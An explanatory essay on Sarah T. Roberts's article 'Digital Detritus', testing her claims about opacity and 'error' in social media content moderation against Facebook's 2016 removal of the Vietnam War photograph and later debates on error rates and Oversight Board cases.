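# Sarah T. Roberts's "Digital Detritus": Error and Opacity in Content Moderation

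## The article and the photograph Facebook removed

In *Digital detritus* (2018), the information scholar Sarah T. Roberts writes about what social media companies call errors in content moderation, the work of deciding which user posts to remove, restrict or leave up. "Detritus" is her word for the material that moderation removes from view. The subtitle, *'Error' and the logic of opacity in social media content moderation*, has "error" in quotation marks because Roberts questions whether such removals are errors at all.

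Roberts came to the subject by studying the people who do the work. Her doctoral dissertation, *Behind the Screen* (2014), was about what she calls commercial content moderation, in which paid workers, often contractors, screen user-generated content (the text, images and video that users create and upload) for a company. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, she recalled that the firms buying this labor regarded it as "mission critical".

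The article appeared in March 2018 in the online journal First Monday, in a special issue on feminist perspectives on digital labor edited by Carolyn Elerding and Roopika Risam. Their *Introduction* (2018) places the collection within digital labor studies, internet studies, and gender and sexualities studies. First Monday's *Volume 23, Number 3* (2018) also includes pieces on the labor of the body behind data and on care work in universities, and in this context moderation appears primarily as a job.

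Roberts argues that removals are tied to a post's commercial value. The best documented case from those years for testing this argument is Facebook's 2016 removal of a famous Vietnam War photograph.

### How Facebook moderated a post in 2016

Platforms screened some posts before they appeared. The legal scholar Kate Klonick (2018) describes the main tool for illegal images, PhotoDNA, in *The New Governors*, which draws on interviews with platform staff and moderators. Like other software of its kind, PhotoDNA recognizes only images already on a list. It converts a picture to grayscale, lays a grid over it and gives each square a number. The resulting signature survives alterations to the picture, so before publishing an upload, the platform can compare its signature with those of about 720,000 known images of child sexual abuse.

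Almost everything else was published immediately, and moderators looked at it only if someone complained, except for terrorist material, which Facebook had teams searching for. Users flagged more than a million items a day. Most of these broke no rule; people often flagged a post because they disagreed with it or with the person who posted it. The screens users clicked through to make a complaint also sorted it, sending suicide threats to an urgent queue and reports of nudity to a slower one.

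Front-line reviewers, many of them in call centers in countries such as the Philippines, India and Turkey, then took posts from the queue. They could remove a post, leave it up or pass it to a supervisor. Supervisors rechecked samples of these decisions and settled disagreements between two reviewers. Lawyers and policy staff, typically at company headquarters, ranked above the supervisors.

Facebook published a set of Community Standards, but its reviewers worked from a much longer internal rulebook of more than eighty pages. Dave Willner, who wrote most of its first draft in 2009, told Klonick that a rule could not ask reviewers to judge whether clothing was ugly. It had to name something that anyone could see, such as "orange hats". The rules were meant to lead any two reviewers, anywhere, to the same verdict on the same picture, which meant leaving out context. A version leaked from the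 contractor oDesk, which only approximates Facebook's own text, contained this line on graphic images: "No exceptions for news or awareness-related context".

A user whose post was removed had to click through a notice about the Community Standards before using the site again, and further violations could bring a suspension. Users could appeal against the loss of a whole profile or page, but not against the removal of a single post. Getting a single picture reconsidered depended on an informal process driven by complaints, which former and serving executives described to Reuters. *Facebook Execs Feel the Heat of the Platform's Biggest Content Controversies* (Toh, 2016), Fortune's version of the Reuters report, explains that regional managers reviewed a removal if it drew more complaints, and that continuing controversy could carry it to a small group of senior executives in the United States.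 Facebook did not announce that it was publishing its internal guidelines and expanding appeals until April 2018, the month after Roberts's article, in *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* (2018).

### The removal and the reversal

Nick Ut of the Associated Press took the photograph, *The Terror of War*, on June 8, 1972. It shows children running down a road from a napalm attack, among them nine-year-old Kim Phuc, naked and badly burned. The media scholar Tarleton Gillespie recounts in *Custodians of the Internet* (2018) that one editor at the agency rejected it because of the girl's frontal nudity, and that the head of the photo department had to argue by telex with New York for an exception. The two offices agreed to send it out without a close-up of the girl alone, and the first version they released was lightly airbrushed. The photograph later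 won a Pulitzer Prize.

In the late summer of 2016, the Norwegian writer Tom Egeland posted the photograph on Facebook as one of seven that had changed the history of warfare. Facebook deleted it. Egeland reposted it and criticized the decision, and Facebook suspended his account for 24 hours and then for three more days. According to *#DearMark* (Hansen, 2016), the open letter that soon made the affair famous, Egeland had passed on Kim Phuc's own criticism of the ban.

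Espen Egil Hansen edited Aftenposten, Norway's largest newspaper, which reported the suspensions and showed the photograph on its Facebook page. Facebook's Hamburg office e-mailed the paper on a Wednesday morning. Techdirt's *Facebook's Arbitrary Censors Strike Again* reproduces the e-mail, in which Facebook explained that it removed any photograph of people "displaying fully nude genitalia or buttocks, or fully nude female breasts". It made exceptions for breastfeeding, photographs of real-world art, and digitally produced images with an educational or satirical purpose, but not for news or history. Facebook conceded that these limits would sometimes affect material shared for legitimate reasons, and asked the paper to remove or pixelate the picture. Less than 24 hours later, before Hansen had replied, Facebook deleted the article and the image.

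Hansen answered on the front page on Friday, September 9, in a letter to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, whom he called "the world's most powerful editor". He complained that Facebook had made rules that did not distinguish child pornography from famous war photographs, applied them without room for judgment, and then punished people for objecting. He asked for rules that varied by region and for different treatment of professional editors.

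Other Norwegians, including the prime minister, Erna Solberg, reposted the picture in protest. Klonick wrote in Slate's *Facebook Under Pressure* (2016) that Facebook took Solberg's post down within hours. In *Dear Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook*, the Association of Norwegian Editors complained that Facebook had also blocked the editor of the online paper Nettavisen for sharing an editorial that carried the image, and that the association's own post of the editorial had disappeared.

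Facebook at first stood by its decision. In a statement quoted by Reuters, the company called it "difficult to create a distinction" that would permit some pictures of naked children and forbid the rest. It reversed the decision on the day Hansen's letter appeared. Fortune (2016) reported that Facebook was making an exception for the picture and would restore it wherever it had removed it. A second Fortune report (2016) quoted the company's explanation that the photograph's "status as an iconic image of historical importance" outweighed the value of removing it.

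Two Facebook executives gave slightly different explanations for the reversal. Justin Osofsky, a vice president, wrote that Facebook had tried to balance expression against protection and had "ended up making a mistake", but that there was often no clear line between nude or violent images of historic significance and those without it. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, told Solberg that screening millions of posts a week case by case was "challenging", even with clear standards. In October, Kaplan and Osofsky (2016) made the exception a policy in *Input From Community and Partners On Our Community Standards*, announcing that Facebook would start to allow more material that people found "newsworthy, significant, or important to the public interest", even where it broke the standards.

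### Who removed the picture

Many people at the time blamed software for the removal. Hansen wrote of "algorithms encoded in your office in California", and the photography magazine LensCulture said that Facebook enforced the relevant rules with PhotoDNA as well as human moderators. The guess was reasonable, since the photograph shows a naked child and PhotoDNA is used to find images of child abuse. But PhotoDNA matches uploads against a list, and someone would first have had to add a Pulitzer-winning news photograph to it. Klonick concludes that Facebook probably removed the picture under its nudity rule, not because it was found to be child pornography. The e-mail from Hamburg supports this, since it cited nudity and offered pixelation as a remedy, which Facebook would be unlikely to do for an image it had listed as child abuse.

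Reporting from inside the company gives more direct evidence that a person removed the post. Aarti Shahani wrote in *With 'Napalm Girl,' Facebook Humans (Not Algorithms) Struggle To Be Editor*, an NPR report published by Texas Public Radio, that a human had flagged the post and a human inside the company had chosen to delete it. Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of policy, had told NPR two months earlier that people handled nearly all removals, with exceptions such as spam attacks, because software could not judge context. Reuters also attributed the first removal to a front-line monitor.

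Reuters also found that this monitor had probably followed instructions. Two former employees said that Facebook had used the photograph in training sessions as an example of a post to remove. Trainers told staff that it broke the rules despite its historical significance, because it showed a naked child in distress, photographed without her consent. Facebook declined to comment. Gillespie builds on the report, writing that a paid human reviewer "almost certainly" removed Egeland's post. "Nor was it an error", he adds. Facebook had encountered the image many times before and had a specific policy on it.

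Shahani says a person flagged the post, while Gillespie allows that it may have been software. Neither explains how Facebook found the later copies so fast, including the prime minister's. These gaps don't affect the main finding, because a flag only sends a picture to a reviewer, who then applies the rule.

### Three things called an error

Osofsky's word "mistake" covers quite different events. The simplest is an enforcement error in the strict sense, a decision that departs from the platform's own rules. Klonick gives a clear example from 2010 and 2011, when Facebook was training its first reviewers in India. Their list of forbidden sexual images ended with a catch-all instruction to take down anything that felt pornographic, and within a day or two they were deleting pictures of open-mouthed kissing, which the company had never meant to ban. Better instructions can fix this kind of error.

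A reviewer can also apply the rule exactly as written and reach a result that almost everyone finds wrong. Better training makes this worse because reviewers then reach the bad result more consistently. In other cases, the decision follows the rules at the time, but the company later changes the rule under pressure and calls the old decision a mistake.

The evidence suggests that Facebook removed *The Terror of War* by correctly applying a bad rule. The most striking evidence is the account of the training sessions, which comes from two unnamed former employees, but the conclusion does not depend on it. In its e-mail to Aftenposten, Facebook stated the nudity rule and applied it accurately, and its first public statement defended the removal. Even when it apologized, as Fortune (2016) reported in October, Facebook explained that its rules had compelled staff to remove the image. When it announced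 the picture's return, it weighed the value of sharing the image against the value of removing it, which would have been unnecessary if the rule had never covered the picture.

The one piece of evidence for a slip is the rulebook leaked from oDesk, which listed child nudity among the subjects that front-line reviewers had to send to a supervisor. If that instruction still held in 2016, a reviewer who deleted Egeland's post without consulting a supervisor skipped a step. Skipping it seems unlikely to have changed the result, because trainers had already settled the question for this picture, and the Hamburg office reached the same answer when it wrote to Aftenposten.

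Whether the rule itself is bad is more debatable. Gillespie, who has no doubt that Facebook followed its policy, still thinks it was a hard call, and the Associated Press had hesitated over the same nudity in 1972. The trainers' point about consent is serious in general but fits this case poorly. KQED reported that during the protests a spokeswoman told a Norwegian newspaper that Kim Phuc "is saddened by those who would focus on the nudity" instead of the picture's message. At the least, a rule meant to protect a child from exposure no longer serves its purpose when it is applied against her stated wishes at age 53.

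Facebook changed its rule under pressure when it restored the photograph. Klonick estimates that it had probably removed the image thousands of times before, but as far as she knows, never from a well-known author, a newspaper editor or a head of government. The photograph was the same in September 2016, but the people complaining were different. On the day of the letter, Mike Masnick's site Techdirt noted that the exceptions listed in Facebook's e-mail seemed to come from past embarrassments, and correctly predicted that historic photographs would be added. Internal files leaked the next year, which The Irish Times described in *Facebook’s secret rulebook on sex, terrorism and violence*, included "newsworthy exceptions" under the heading "terror of war", but still barred images of child nudity in the context of the Holocaust.

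Outsiders can tell whether this removal was an error or a policy only because so much of the case leaked or became public. In the same months, Facebook disabled the accounts of editors at two widely read Palestinian publications and told Reuters that this was simply an error. It also blamed a technical glitch when a video of the aftermath of a police shooting in Minnesota disappeared and came back, but a spokeswoman declined to explain the glitch. Either explanation may be true, but nobody outside the company could check without knowing the rule, the flag or the reviewer's reasons.

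## Roberts's argument: secrecy and commercial value

In 2016 outsiders had to rely on Facebook's own account of what had gone wrong, and Roberts regards this as normal for the industry. She argues that platforms keep their moderation vague and secret as a working principle of the business, which she calls the logic of opacity. She then moves from secrecy to a larger claim about money. In its strongest form, her argument in *Digital Detritus* has five steps.

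1. Platforms moderate under nebulous rules, through procedures that users never see.
2. A user who loses a post therefore cannot tell whether the moderator followed a rule or broke one.
3. When a removal causes a scandal, the company calls it an error. The word makes the removal look like an exception and draws attention away from the rule.
4. People debate whether anyone should regulate social media, but the platforms are "already highly regulated" from within, by the companies' own moderation.
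5. This private regulation serves the business. What finally counts is a post's value as "a potentially revenue-generating commodity", the criterion "to which all moderation decisions are ultimately reduced".

Roberts concludes that the resulting commercial spaces have little to offer anyone who wants to challenge the status quo, and "may serve to reify and consolidate power rather than confront it". Reifying power means making it look like a fixed part of the world.

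Roberts's claim about commercial value needs evidence beyond secrecy. A company that cared only about revenue would have reasons to hide its rules, but so would one that worried about people exploiting loopholes.

Roberts argues that platforms call whatever users post "content" and want it to circulate and bring in views, participation and advertising revenue. By that standard, the harm in the photograph *The Terror of War* lay in the girl's naked body, and the war that had burned her did not count. Roberts writes that, as a commodity, "this image does not fit".

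Roberts gets one detail wrong when she writes that this logic "categorizes it as child pornography". Facebook applied its nudity rule. The correction strengthens her argument. The law would have left Facebook no choice about child pornography, but Facebook wrote the nudity rule itself and had already made exceptions for breastfeeding and art. It could have added one for war photographs but had not.

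### From exported garbage to PhotoDNA

Roberts had used the phrase "digital detritus" two years earlier, in her essay *Digital Refuse* (2016). The essay opens with fifty containers of garbage, including dirty adult diapers, that a Canadian company had shipped to Manila labeled as recycling. The containers sat in the harbor for more than two years while the owner refused to take them back and the Canadian government said it lacked jurisdiction and money.

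Roberts compares content moderation with the handling of electronic waste. Companies in rich countries send disturbing posts to contractors in the Philippines, where other workers take apart those countries' discarded electronics. The layers of contractors let a company deny responsibility for how the work affects people, and its users never see what the moderators removed. Roberts says the comparison has limits, because moderators do not face the physical dangers of dismantling electronics, and an outsourced office job in Manila can be comfortable and fairly well paid.

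The detritus in that essay is mostly vile material, including abuse, torture and posts meant to shock. Moderators told Roberts that the work was like sitting in "a cesspool". The war photograph is quite different, because newspapers had printed it for decades and it became waste only when Facebook removed it. This makes the metaphor somewhat weaker. The diapers were garbage before anyone shipped them, but calling the photograph detritus doesn't explain why Facebook removed it.

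In a later chapter, *Abuse* (2021), Roberts writes of "digital errata/detritus". She argues that the whole body of removed material has a meaning that no single item shows, though each removal may look like an isolated scrap or slip. Her example is PhotoDNA, whose operators must keep a record of the abuse images they have already found in order to recognize new copies. The collection "grows by subtraction" because everything that platforms remove from view can add to it. Roberts calls it an "archive of absence" and traces it to the same logic of opacity by which platforms solicit, circulate and profit from users' posts.

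The concept fits PhotoDNA less well than it fits the photograph. Possessing the images it detects is usually a crime, and showing them would harm the victims again, so a commercial motive isn't needed to explain why the public cannot see them. Hardly anyone objects to the removals. In a passage Roberts quotes, Hany Farid, the computer scientist who developed the system, wrote that it removed more than ten million images in 2016 without any disputed takedowns.

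Her criticism is stronger on how the collection works and whom it serves. The collection will keep a record of someone's abuse indefinitely, and it is unclear how many victims know this. An operator could explain such things to victims and the public without showing anyone a picture.

### How much the secrecy explains

The best evidence for hidden rules comes from moderators whom Roberts interviewed. In *Commercial Content Moderation* (2016), she quotes a 24-year-old she calls Max Breen, who worked at a Silicon Valley firm she calls MegaTech. He told her that the firm had "very, very specific itemized internal policies" and kept them from the public because people would otherwise skirt them. A department of four or five people set the policies and met the moderators every week. Under one policy, blackface did not count as hate speech by default. Breen said he had "probably ten meltdowns"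 over this rule. His superiors listened to his repeated objections but never changed it.

A user who reported a blackface video to MegaTech and saw it stay up could not have learned any of this. Roberts argues that the video would seem to that user to be there naturally, as part of the culture, when in fact a few people in a conference room had decided to allow it. This example is her best support for the claim that platforms are already regulated from within. She acknowledges that it is limited, because moderators mostly wait for flags, and much of what stays on a platform is there only because nobody complained.

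The photograph case is a less clear example of secrecy. Facebook told Aftenposten which rule it was applying, but did not say that its trainers had already used this picture as an example. Anyone who knew that would have read the later apology for a "mistake" differently.

Part of the argument was soon outdated, because Facebook published its internal guidelines the month after the article appeared. But platforms can also demote a post instead of deleting it, so that fewer people see it. *Remove or Reduce*, an article on the ethics of this practice, finds that the policies are very vague and that platforms typically do not notify the people affected. Users call some of this "shadowbanning", a word without an agreed definition. *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (Blog of the APA, 2025) argues that this ambiguity lets a platform deny shadowbanning while it moderates posts without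 telling anyone. This is close to what Roberts means by opacity as a working principle, because the vagueness is useful to the company.

Good evidence supports the claim that users cannot tell whether a post was removed under a rule or by mistake. *What Do We Mean* (2019), an article on transparency in the International Journal of Communication, links users' confusion to the lack of good data on how platforms make decisions. The researcher Sarah Myers West, whom Roberts cites, found that users without an official explanation develop "folk theories" about why their posts disappeared. Even Hansen, who had Facebook's e-mail, blamed an algorithm.

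Roberts's point about the word "error" fits the photograph best, because Facebook had taught its staff to delete the picture and then called the deletion a mistake. Ananny and Hudson (2025), in *Oops?*, an introduction to a collection of studies on technological failures, suggest asking of any error "who has the power to diagnose" the breakdown. Facebook wrote the rule, applied it and then diagnosed the failure itself.

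Calling the case an error did not protect the rule for long, though. Within about six weeks, Facebook announced an exception for newsworthy posts. The case also doesn't show that other reported errors were really policies, since reviewers do make mistakes, as they did in India with the pictures of kissing. But the photograph does show that a company's claim of error can't be confirmed until someone outside the company has seen the rule.

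### Does revenue decide?

Roberts had already tied moderation to money in the 2016 chapter. There she describes rewatching violent videos on YouTube and noticing that advertisements ran before several of them. She gives the share price of YouTube's parent company, Google, and infers that the decision about what stays up "must, at some level, be a monetary one". Breen told her what the blackface rule was and that the firm would not change it, but in the passages she quotes he does not say that the firm kept it for the revenue. Roberts supplies that reason herself, arguing that a platform with a reputation for being too restrictive would lose users, and with them the audience it offers advertisers. Her explanation is plausible, but so is a sincere belief in free expression, which she allows may also play a part.

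The same chapter describes moderation policy as a balance between attracting users and advertisers, answering to local laws and norms, and pleasing shareholders. *Digital Detritus*, published two years later, claims that a single criterion decides everything. The photograph does not support this stronger claim, since none of the reasons Facebook's trainers reportedly gave for deleting it concerned revenue.

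The claim is hard to believe as a description of individual decisions. Discard Studies' *No insides on the outsides* (2019), an essay on moderators as waste workers, cites reporting that moderators at a Dublin contractor had 20 to 30 seconds for each decision. A reviewer applying a rulebook that quickly is not estimating what a post will earn. The claim is much more credible about the people who write the rulebook, since they know what keeps users and advertisers on the site.

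Even there it is difficult to test, because shocking material attracts a great many viewers but repels some advertisers, so a company can have a commercial reason to keep it or to remove it. One of Roberts's own examples is a video that Hillary Adams posted of her father, a judge, beating her when she was a teenager. It drew more than two million views in two days, and YouTube let it spread although its guidelines appeared to forbid it. The world-famous photograph that Facebook removed was also both popular and likely to offend, so neither popularity nor the risk of offense alone explains both decisions. Someone who looks only at the outcome can find a commercial reason for either. Because the videos were on YouTube and the photograph was on Facebook, a difference between the two companies' rules may be enough to explain the outcomes.

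A rule against child nudity also has obvious reasons unrelated to advertising. Gillespie notes that nearly all societies have firm legal and cultural prohibitions on child nudity. The rule protects children, who cannot agree to publication, and a charity running a photo-sharing site would probably adopt a similar rule.

Roberts's best answer is that Facebook had a nudity rule because of law and child protection, but made it so crude for financial reasons. The Associated Press had debated this picture before releasing it. Facebook could have paid for that kind of judgment, at least for well-known news photographs, but it built a system that let reviewers work fast without considering context.

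Her later chapter contains some evidence for this answer. Farid recalled a 2008 meeting at which technology companies discussed images of child abuse. He heard repeatedly how hard it was to remove them "without interfering with the business interests of the titans of tech". Companies could have slowed down uploads or paid for more human moderators, but Roberts takes him to mean that these options were not up for debate. The companies settled on a technical solution, which became PhotoDNA. Everyone at the meeting had legal and moral reasons to act, but the business model still limited what they would consider.

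This version is more convincing than the one in *Digital Detritus*, and it claims less. Money limits how much care a company will take over a decision, but the decision itself can depend on law, safety or taste. This version would also apply to decisions that nobody made for profit, which the original wording does not easily cover.

### One photograph and all decisions

No single case could support Roberts's "all," and this one was unusual, since most removals do not involve a Pulitzer Prize or a prime minister. In *Expanding the debate about content moderation* (2020), Roberts, Gillespie and other scholars complain that debates about moderation "tend to be driven by high-profile incidents" and to focus on the largest American platforms. The removal of the photograph is such an incident. It can show that what a company calls an error is not always a slip, and how a bad rule produces a bad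 removal. To find out how often this happens, a researcher would need a large sample of ordinary removals, with the rule and the reviewer's reason for each. The companies have those records, so the secrecy that Roberts describes also makes her theory harder to test.

The evidence for Roberts's conclusion about power is mixed. The photograph supports it, because Facebook relented only when its rule affected prominent people. But the 2016 chapter says YouTube carried videos of police killings, including those of Oscar Grant, Eric Garner and twelve-year-old Tamir Rice. Many such videos contradicted the police account, and Roberts thinks few people would have listened to anyone who disputed that account without them. Commercial platforms gave those families a way to confront power, regardless of what the companies earned from the views. Roberts's own evidence therefore justifies her caution in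 writing only that such spaces "may" consolidate power.

### Gillespie's version of the commodity

A month before *Digital Detritus* appeared, Gillespie published an excerpt from his book on Techdirt under the title *Moderation Is The Commodity*. Like Roberts, he connects moderation with what platforms sell, but he considers moderation itself the commodity. He argues that anyone can build a website where people post whatever they like, but that such a site would soon fill with hate and pornography and lose its users. Platforms offer a sorted selection instead. They remove some posts, recommend others and feature a few, adjusting what people see to produce the "right" feed and the "right" kind of community. Gillespie adds that "right" can mean ethical, legal, or whatever increases engagement and advertising revenue.

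Gillespie's account better explains how platforms treat posts that are both popular and upsetting. A platform may remove a picture that would attract many viewers because it wants the whole site to feel safe, so the post's own value need not decide whether it stays up. His account also allows for motives other than profit, which Roberts's wording excludes, but it lacks her attention to the material that disappears and the workers who have to look at it. Gillespie rejects the image of cleaning up, writing that if moderation is the essence of what platforms do, it makes no sense to treat it as "a mess to be swept up". He wants platforms to share the judgment with the public, as well as the work of flagging.

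### Early readers

Stephen Downes, a Canadian who writes about online learning, discussed the article the month it came out. He quoted its central claim about revenue and its conclusion about power, adding, "Which seems right to me". He then applied the idea to a Wired article on Donald Trump's use of Facebook, written by a former Facebook employee whose job had been to make money from data. Downes considered the piece an advertorial and argued that people who buy advertising products select what others see, both on Facebook and in magazines. He applies Roberts's argument but shifts the subject from what moderators remove to what people pay to promote, and he offers no new evidence about moderation.

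The essay in Discard Studies seems more closely related to "Digital Detritus", since it treats moderation as a form of waste disposal. It uses Roberts's term "commercial content moderation" but cites her only in passing. Its theory comes from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who held that any system of order produces dirt by rejecting what does not belong. The essay extends this idea to the moderators, whose employers stop providing counseling when they leave, even though the damage stays with them.

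It also offers an explanation for bad decisions that has little to do with revenue. Facebook's rules on hateful posts followed American anti-discrimination law, which the essay describes as protecting groups defined by race, religion or gender but not by age. Because "Black children" combined a protected category with an unprotected one, Facebook left up racist posts about Black children while removing insults to men. It is hard to see how Facebook could have profited from this. Discard Studies attributes such results to the attempt to apply one country's categories to posts from everywhere, with rules precise enough for any two reviewers to agree.

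## The contrary view: mistakes are unavoidable at scale

A defender of the platforms can accept that Facebook misdescribed the removal of one war photograph and still hold that most bad removals are ordinary mistakes. The argument rests on volume. In the last three months of 2020, Facebook acted on more than 105 million pieces of content, about 1.1 million a day, not counting spam and fake accounts. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek gives these figures in *Governing Online Speech* (2021) and notes that they exclude the posts Facebook considered and left alone. Even courts, which have far more time for each case, get some speech cases wrong.

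A hypothetical platform that made ten million moderation decisions a day and got 99 percent of them right would still make 100,000 mistakes a day, or more than 36 million a year. With that many mistakes, a journalist could always find an outrageous one.

Even with 99 percent accuracy, many people whose posts are removed will have broken no rules. Suppose that 500,000 of the ten million posts break the rules, and that the platform misjudges one percent of those posts and one percent of the acceptable ones. It leaves up 5,000 posts that it should have removed and wrongly removes 95,000. Altogether it removes 590,000 posts, so about one removal in six is wrong. This can happen without anyone being careless or dishonest, because acceptable posts so outnumber the others that even a small error rate among them produces many wrongful removals.

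The platform can reduce that number, but usually at a price. Moderation software often scores each post for how likely it is to break a rule, and removes those that score above a chosen threshold. A higher threshold spares more acceptable posts and lets through more of the violating ones. With invented figures again, the choice might look like this:

| Setting | Acceptable posts removed | Violating posts left up | All wrong decisions | Share of removals that are wrong |
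|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 16% |
| Higher threshold | 40,000 | 30,000 | 70,000 | 8% |

With the higher threshold, the platform makes 30 percent fewer mistakes and could truthfully announce an improvement, although six times as many violating posts stay up. Whether moderation has improved depends on what those posts contain. Leaving up an extra 25,000 spam messages a day may be justified if it prevents the removal of 55,000 acceptable posts, but leaving up that many more death threats probably is not.

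According to a study for the European Parliament that Douek quotes, the trade-off between the two kinds of error holds "at a given level of technical performance". Better software can reduce both, and so can giving human reviewers more time. The argument from scale is weak here because, although some mistakes are unavoidable, their number depends partly on how much the company decides to spend on performance.

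### Choosing errors openly

Douek's main example is an advertising ban. In March 2020 Facebook prohibited advertisements for medical masks to stop pandemic profiteering. Reporters found that its software was soon blocking volunteers who sewed masks for medical workers, while letting some scammers' advertisements through. Douek thinks these findings prove little, since anyone who looks for wrongful removals and missed violations under any rule will find some. She considers it more useful to ask what error rates are acceptable, and whether Facebook should have preferred to block some volunteers or to miss some scammers.

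Companies already estimate in private how many acceptable posts a new rule would catch. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, has described how its staff did this by testing draft rules on random samples of posts. Facebook took nearly a year to write its ban on white nationalism, largely because it was working out what other content the ban might catch.

Even detecting images of child abuse, which almost everyone wants removed, involves a trade-off between kinds of error. When the internet company Cloudflare offered its customers a tool for finding these images, it let each customer choose how closely a picture must match a known image. A strict setting would miss altered copies, and a loose one could overwhelm investigators with false alarms.

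Douek wants platforms to make such choices publicly. They should give reasons for their rules, state and defend their error rates, and offer a dependable way to reverse mistakes, so that users don't need press coverage to get one fixed. Regulators should check whether the whole system works, as auditors check a bank's controls, rather than punish single errors, because a company that risks a penalty for every harmful post it misses, but none for removing a harmless one, will remove too much.

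Planning to silence some people wrongly is uncomfortable. Douek replies that legal systems have always planned for errors, for instance when they set the burden of proof, but have been less candid about it. The pandemic offers some evidence that people will accept candor about mistakes. When Facebook, Twitter and YouTube sent their moderators home and relied more on software, they warned that they would make more mistakes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that usually criticizes automated moderation, credited them for saying so and mainly urged them to make the change temporary.

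Douek agrees with Roberts about secrecy. Douek cites "Digital Detritus" and uses its phrase "logic of opacity" for the main danger in this approach, that error rates could become an excuse for neglect. In August 2020 a militia used its Facebook page to urge supporters to come armed to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. Facebook left the page up, which Mark Zuckerberg attributed to an "operational mistake". It later emerged that users had reported the militia's event 455 times, which made up 66 percent of all event reports that day. Overlooking such a large share of event reports is a failure of the system rather than bad luck.

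Roberts traces moderation decisions to a post's commercial value, whereas Douek expects many bad decisions whatever the company's motives. Douek's account fits the blocked mask makers better, since Facebook had no evident commercial reason to reject their advertisements. It fits the war photograph less well, because Facebook had reportedly trained its staff to remove it. Douek nevertheless writes of Facebook "accidentally removing" the photograph, repeating the company's version of events despite citing Roberts on this very danger.

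### Klonick's reply

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) takes the argument further. She contends that scholars and lawmakers picture moderation as a sort of court, where officials apply written rules to one post after another. As a result, she argues, they demand more notices and appeals for individual users, when the important decisions are made earlier, in the design of the system.

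Klonick replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023) that no such standard picture exists. Douek cites eight scholarly works as evidence of it, and Klonick rereads several of them. Douek quotes a line from Rebecca MacKinnon's 2012 book, for instance, that compares Facebook's policy staff to lawmakers, judge, jury and police. Just before that line, MacKinnon describes "a system that combines automated software" with human review. Klonick's own 2018 article described the vast majority of moderation as automatic.

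Klonick also explains why so many scholars wrote about the human side of moderation. Roberts recalled reading in a 2010 newspaper article that people were paid to screen posts. She asked friends and professors who studied the internet whether they had heard of the job, and none had. Scholars who described the reviewers filled a gap in the account of the system, but they didn't claim that reviewers were the whole system.

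Klonick has the better of the argument about the history, at least for the works she quotes at length. But the history doesn't settle what to do about bad decisions, and she and Douek are closer on that question than the tone of the argument suggests. Klonick accepts that perfection is impossible and that single appeals often bring users too little, too late. She objects mainly to Douek's proposal that a government agency oversee the quality of moderation, because nobody has defined "quality" and the agency would be supervising speech.

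Douek also warns about disclosure. The management scholar Ethan Bernstein found that factory workers who were watched more closely could become better at hiding what they did. A platform that has to publish its error rate might likewise learn to make the rate look good. This is a reason for outsiders to check the figures, which she also recommends.

### What companies have reason to hide

Companies reasonably defend some secrecy on the grounds that abusers study the rules to get around them. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, people uploaded at least 800 visually distinct versions of the video to Facebook, altered to escape detection. Companies should also keep reviewers' identities secret, because a person who has lost an account may want revenge on whoever made the decision.

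Neither reason covers everything that companies keep secret. The people who altered the Christchurch video knew that Facebook prohibited it. They were trying to defeat the detection software, and a company can publish the rule while keeping confidential how that software works. It can also explain a decision without naming the person who made it.

The evasion argument is stronger when the exact wording of a rule shows people how to stay just inside it. If users know they may discuss a terrorist's prison conditions, someone who wants to praise the terrorist might disguise the praise as concern about those conditions. But if the platform hides that exception, people with legitimate concerns may avoid the subject because they think it's banned, and they have no rule to cite in an appeal if a moderator wrongly removes their post.

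### The breast cancer post

The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review selected moderation decisions on its platforms, dealt with both kinds of problem in 2021, when Meta was still called Facebook. Its decision in *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* concerned a picture a user in Brazil posted on Instagram in October 2020, during an annual breast cancer awareness campaign. The picture contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of them showing uncovered nipples. Software trained to find nudity removed it, although Facebook's rules expressly allowed nipples in posts about breast cancer awareness. The software failed to recognize the words "Breast Cancer", written in Portuguese at the top of the image.

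This was an enforcement error in the strict sense. In *Oversight Board Selects Case on Breast Cancer Symptoms and Nudity* (2020), Facebook acknowledged the error, said it had restored the post, and welcomed the Board's review.

In its filings, however, Facebook asked the Board not to hear the case. The Board's charter lets people appeal when they disagree with Facebook's decision, and Facebook argued that restoring the post had ended the disagreement. It also argued that the Board should consider only the outcome, not whether software or a person had removed the picture.

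The Board rejected the first argument because the user and Facebook still disagreed when the user ran out of internal appeals. Otherwise, Facebook could have ended any case by reversing its decision as soon as the Board chose it, making the Board one more stage in the company's own complaints process. Restoring the post in December also could not make up for its absence during the October campaign.

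The second argument matters more to the meaning of "error". If only the outcome counts, Facebook made one mistake and corrected it, but the method explains why the mistake happened and lasted. Facebook had let software enforce a rule with an exception that depended on context, and the Board could not establish that any person had looked at the user's appeal. Facebook noticed the error only because the Board picked the case. Instagram's guidelines, which the removal notice quoted, did not mention the breast cancer exception, so a user who checked them would have concluded that the removal was correct.

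Monteiro, Martins and colleagues (2021) at InternetLab, a Brazilian research center, told the Board in *InternetLab’s comment on Oversight Board case 2020-004-IG-UA* that this was not an isolated incident. They blamed a policy that removes nudity by default and makes few exceptions. The Board's remedy was closer to Douek's approach. It recommended that Facebook continuously audit a representative sample of automated removals and publish how many were reversed by human reviewers. It also asked Facebook to let users appeal automated removals under the nudity rule to a human. In a later case about a wrongly removed breast cancer post, the Board noted that Meta had declined to provide these appeals after assessing their feasibility.

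### The lost guidance

The other decision, *Öcalan's isolation*, is harder to classify. Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), has been in a Turkish island prison since 1999. Facebook listed both Öcalan and the party as dangerous and removed posts that supported them. In January 2021 an Instagram user in the United States posted Öcalan's picture and urged people to discuss ending his solitary confinement, through protests, legal action, reading groups and memes. The post did not mention the PKK, call for Öcalan's release or endorse violence. Software flagged it, and a moderator removed it as a call to support Öcalan and the PKK. Facebook told the user that it lacked the capacity to hear appeals because of the pandemic, but a second moderator reviewed the post and agreed with the first.

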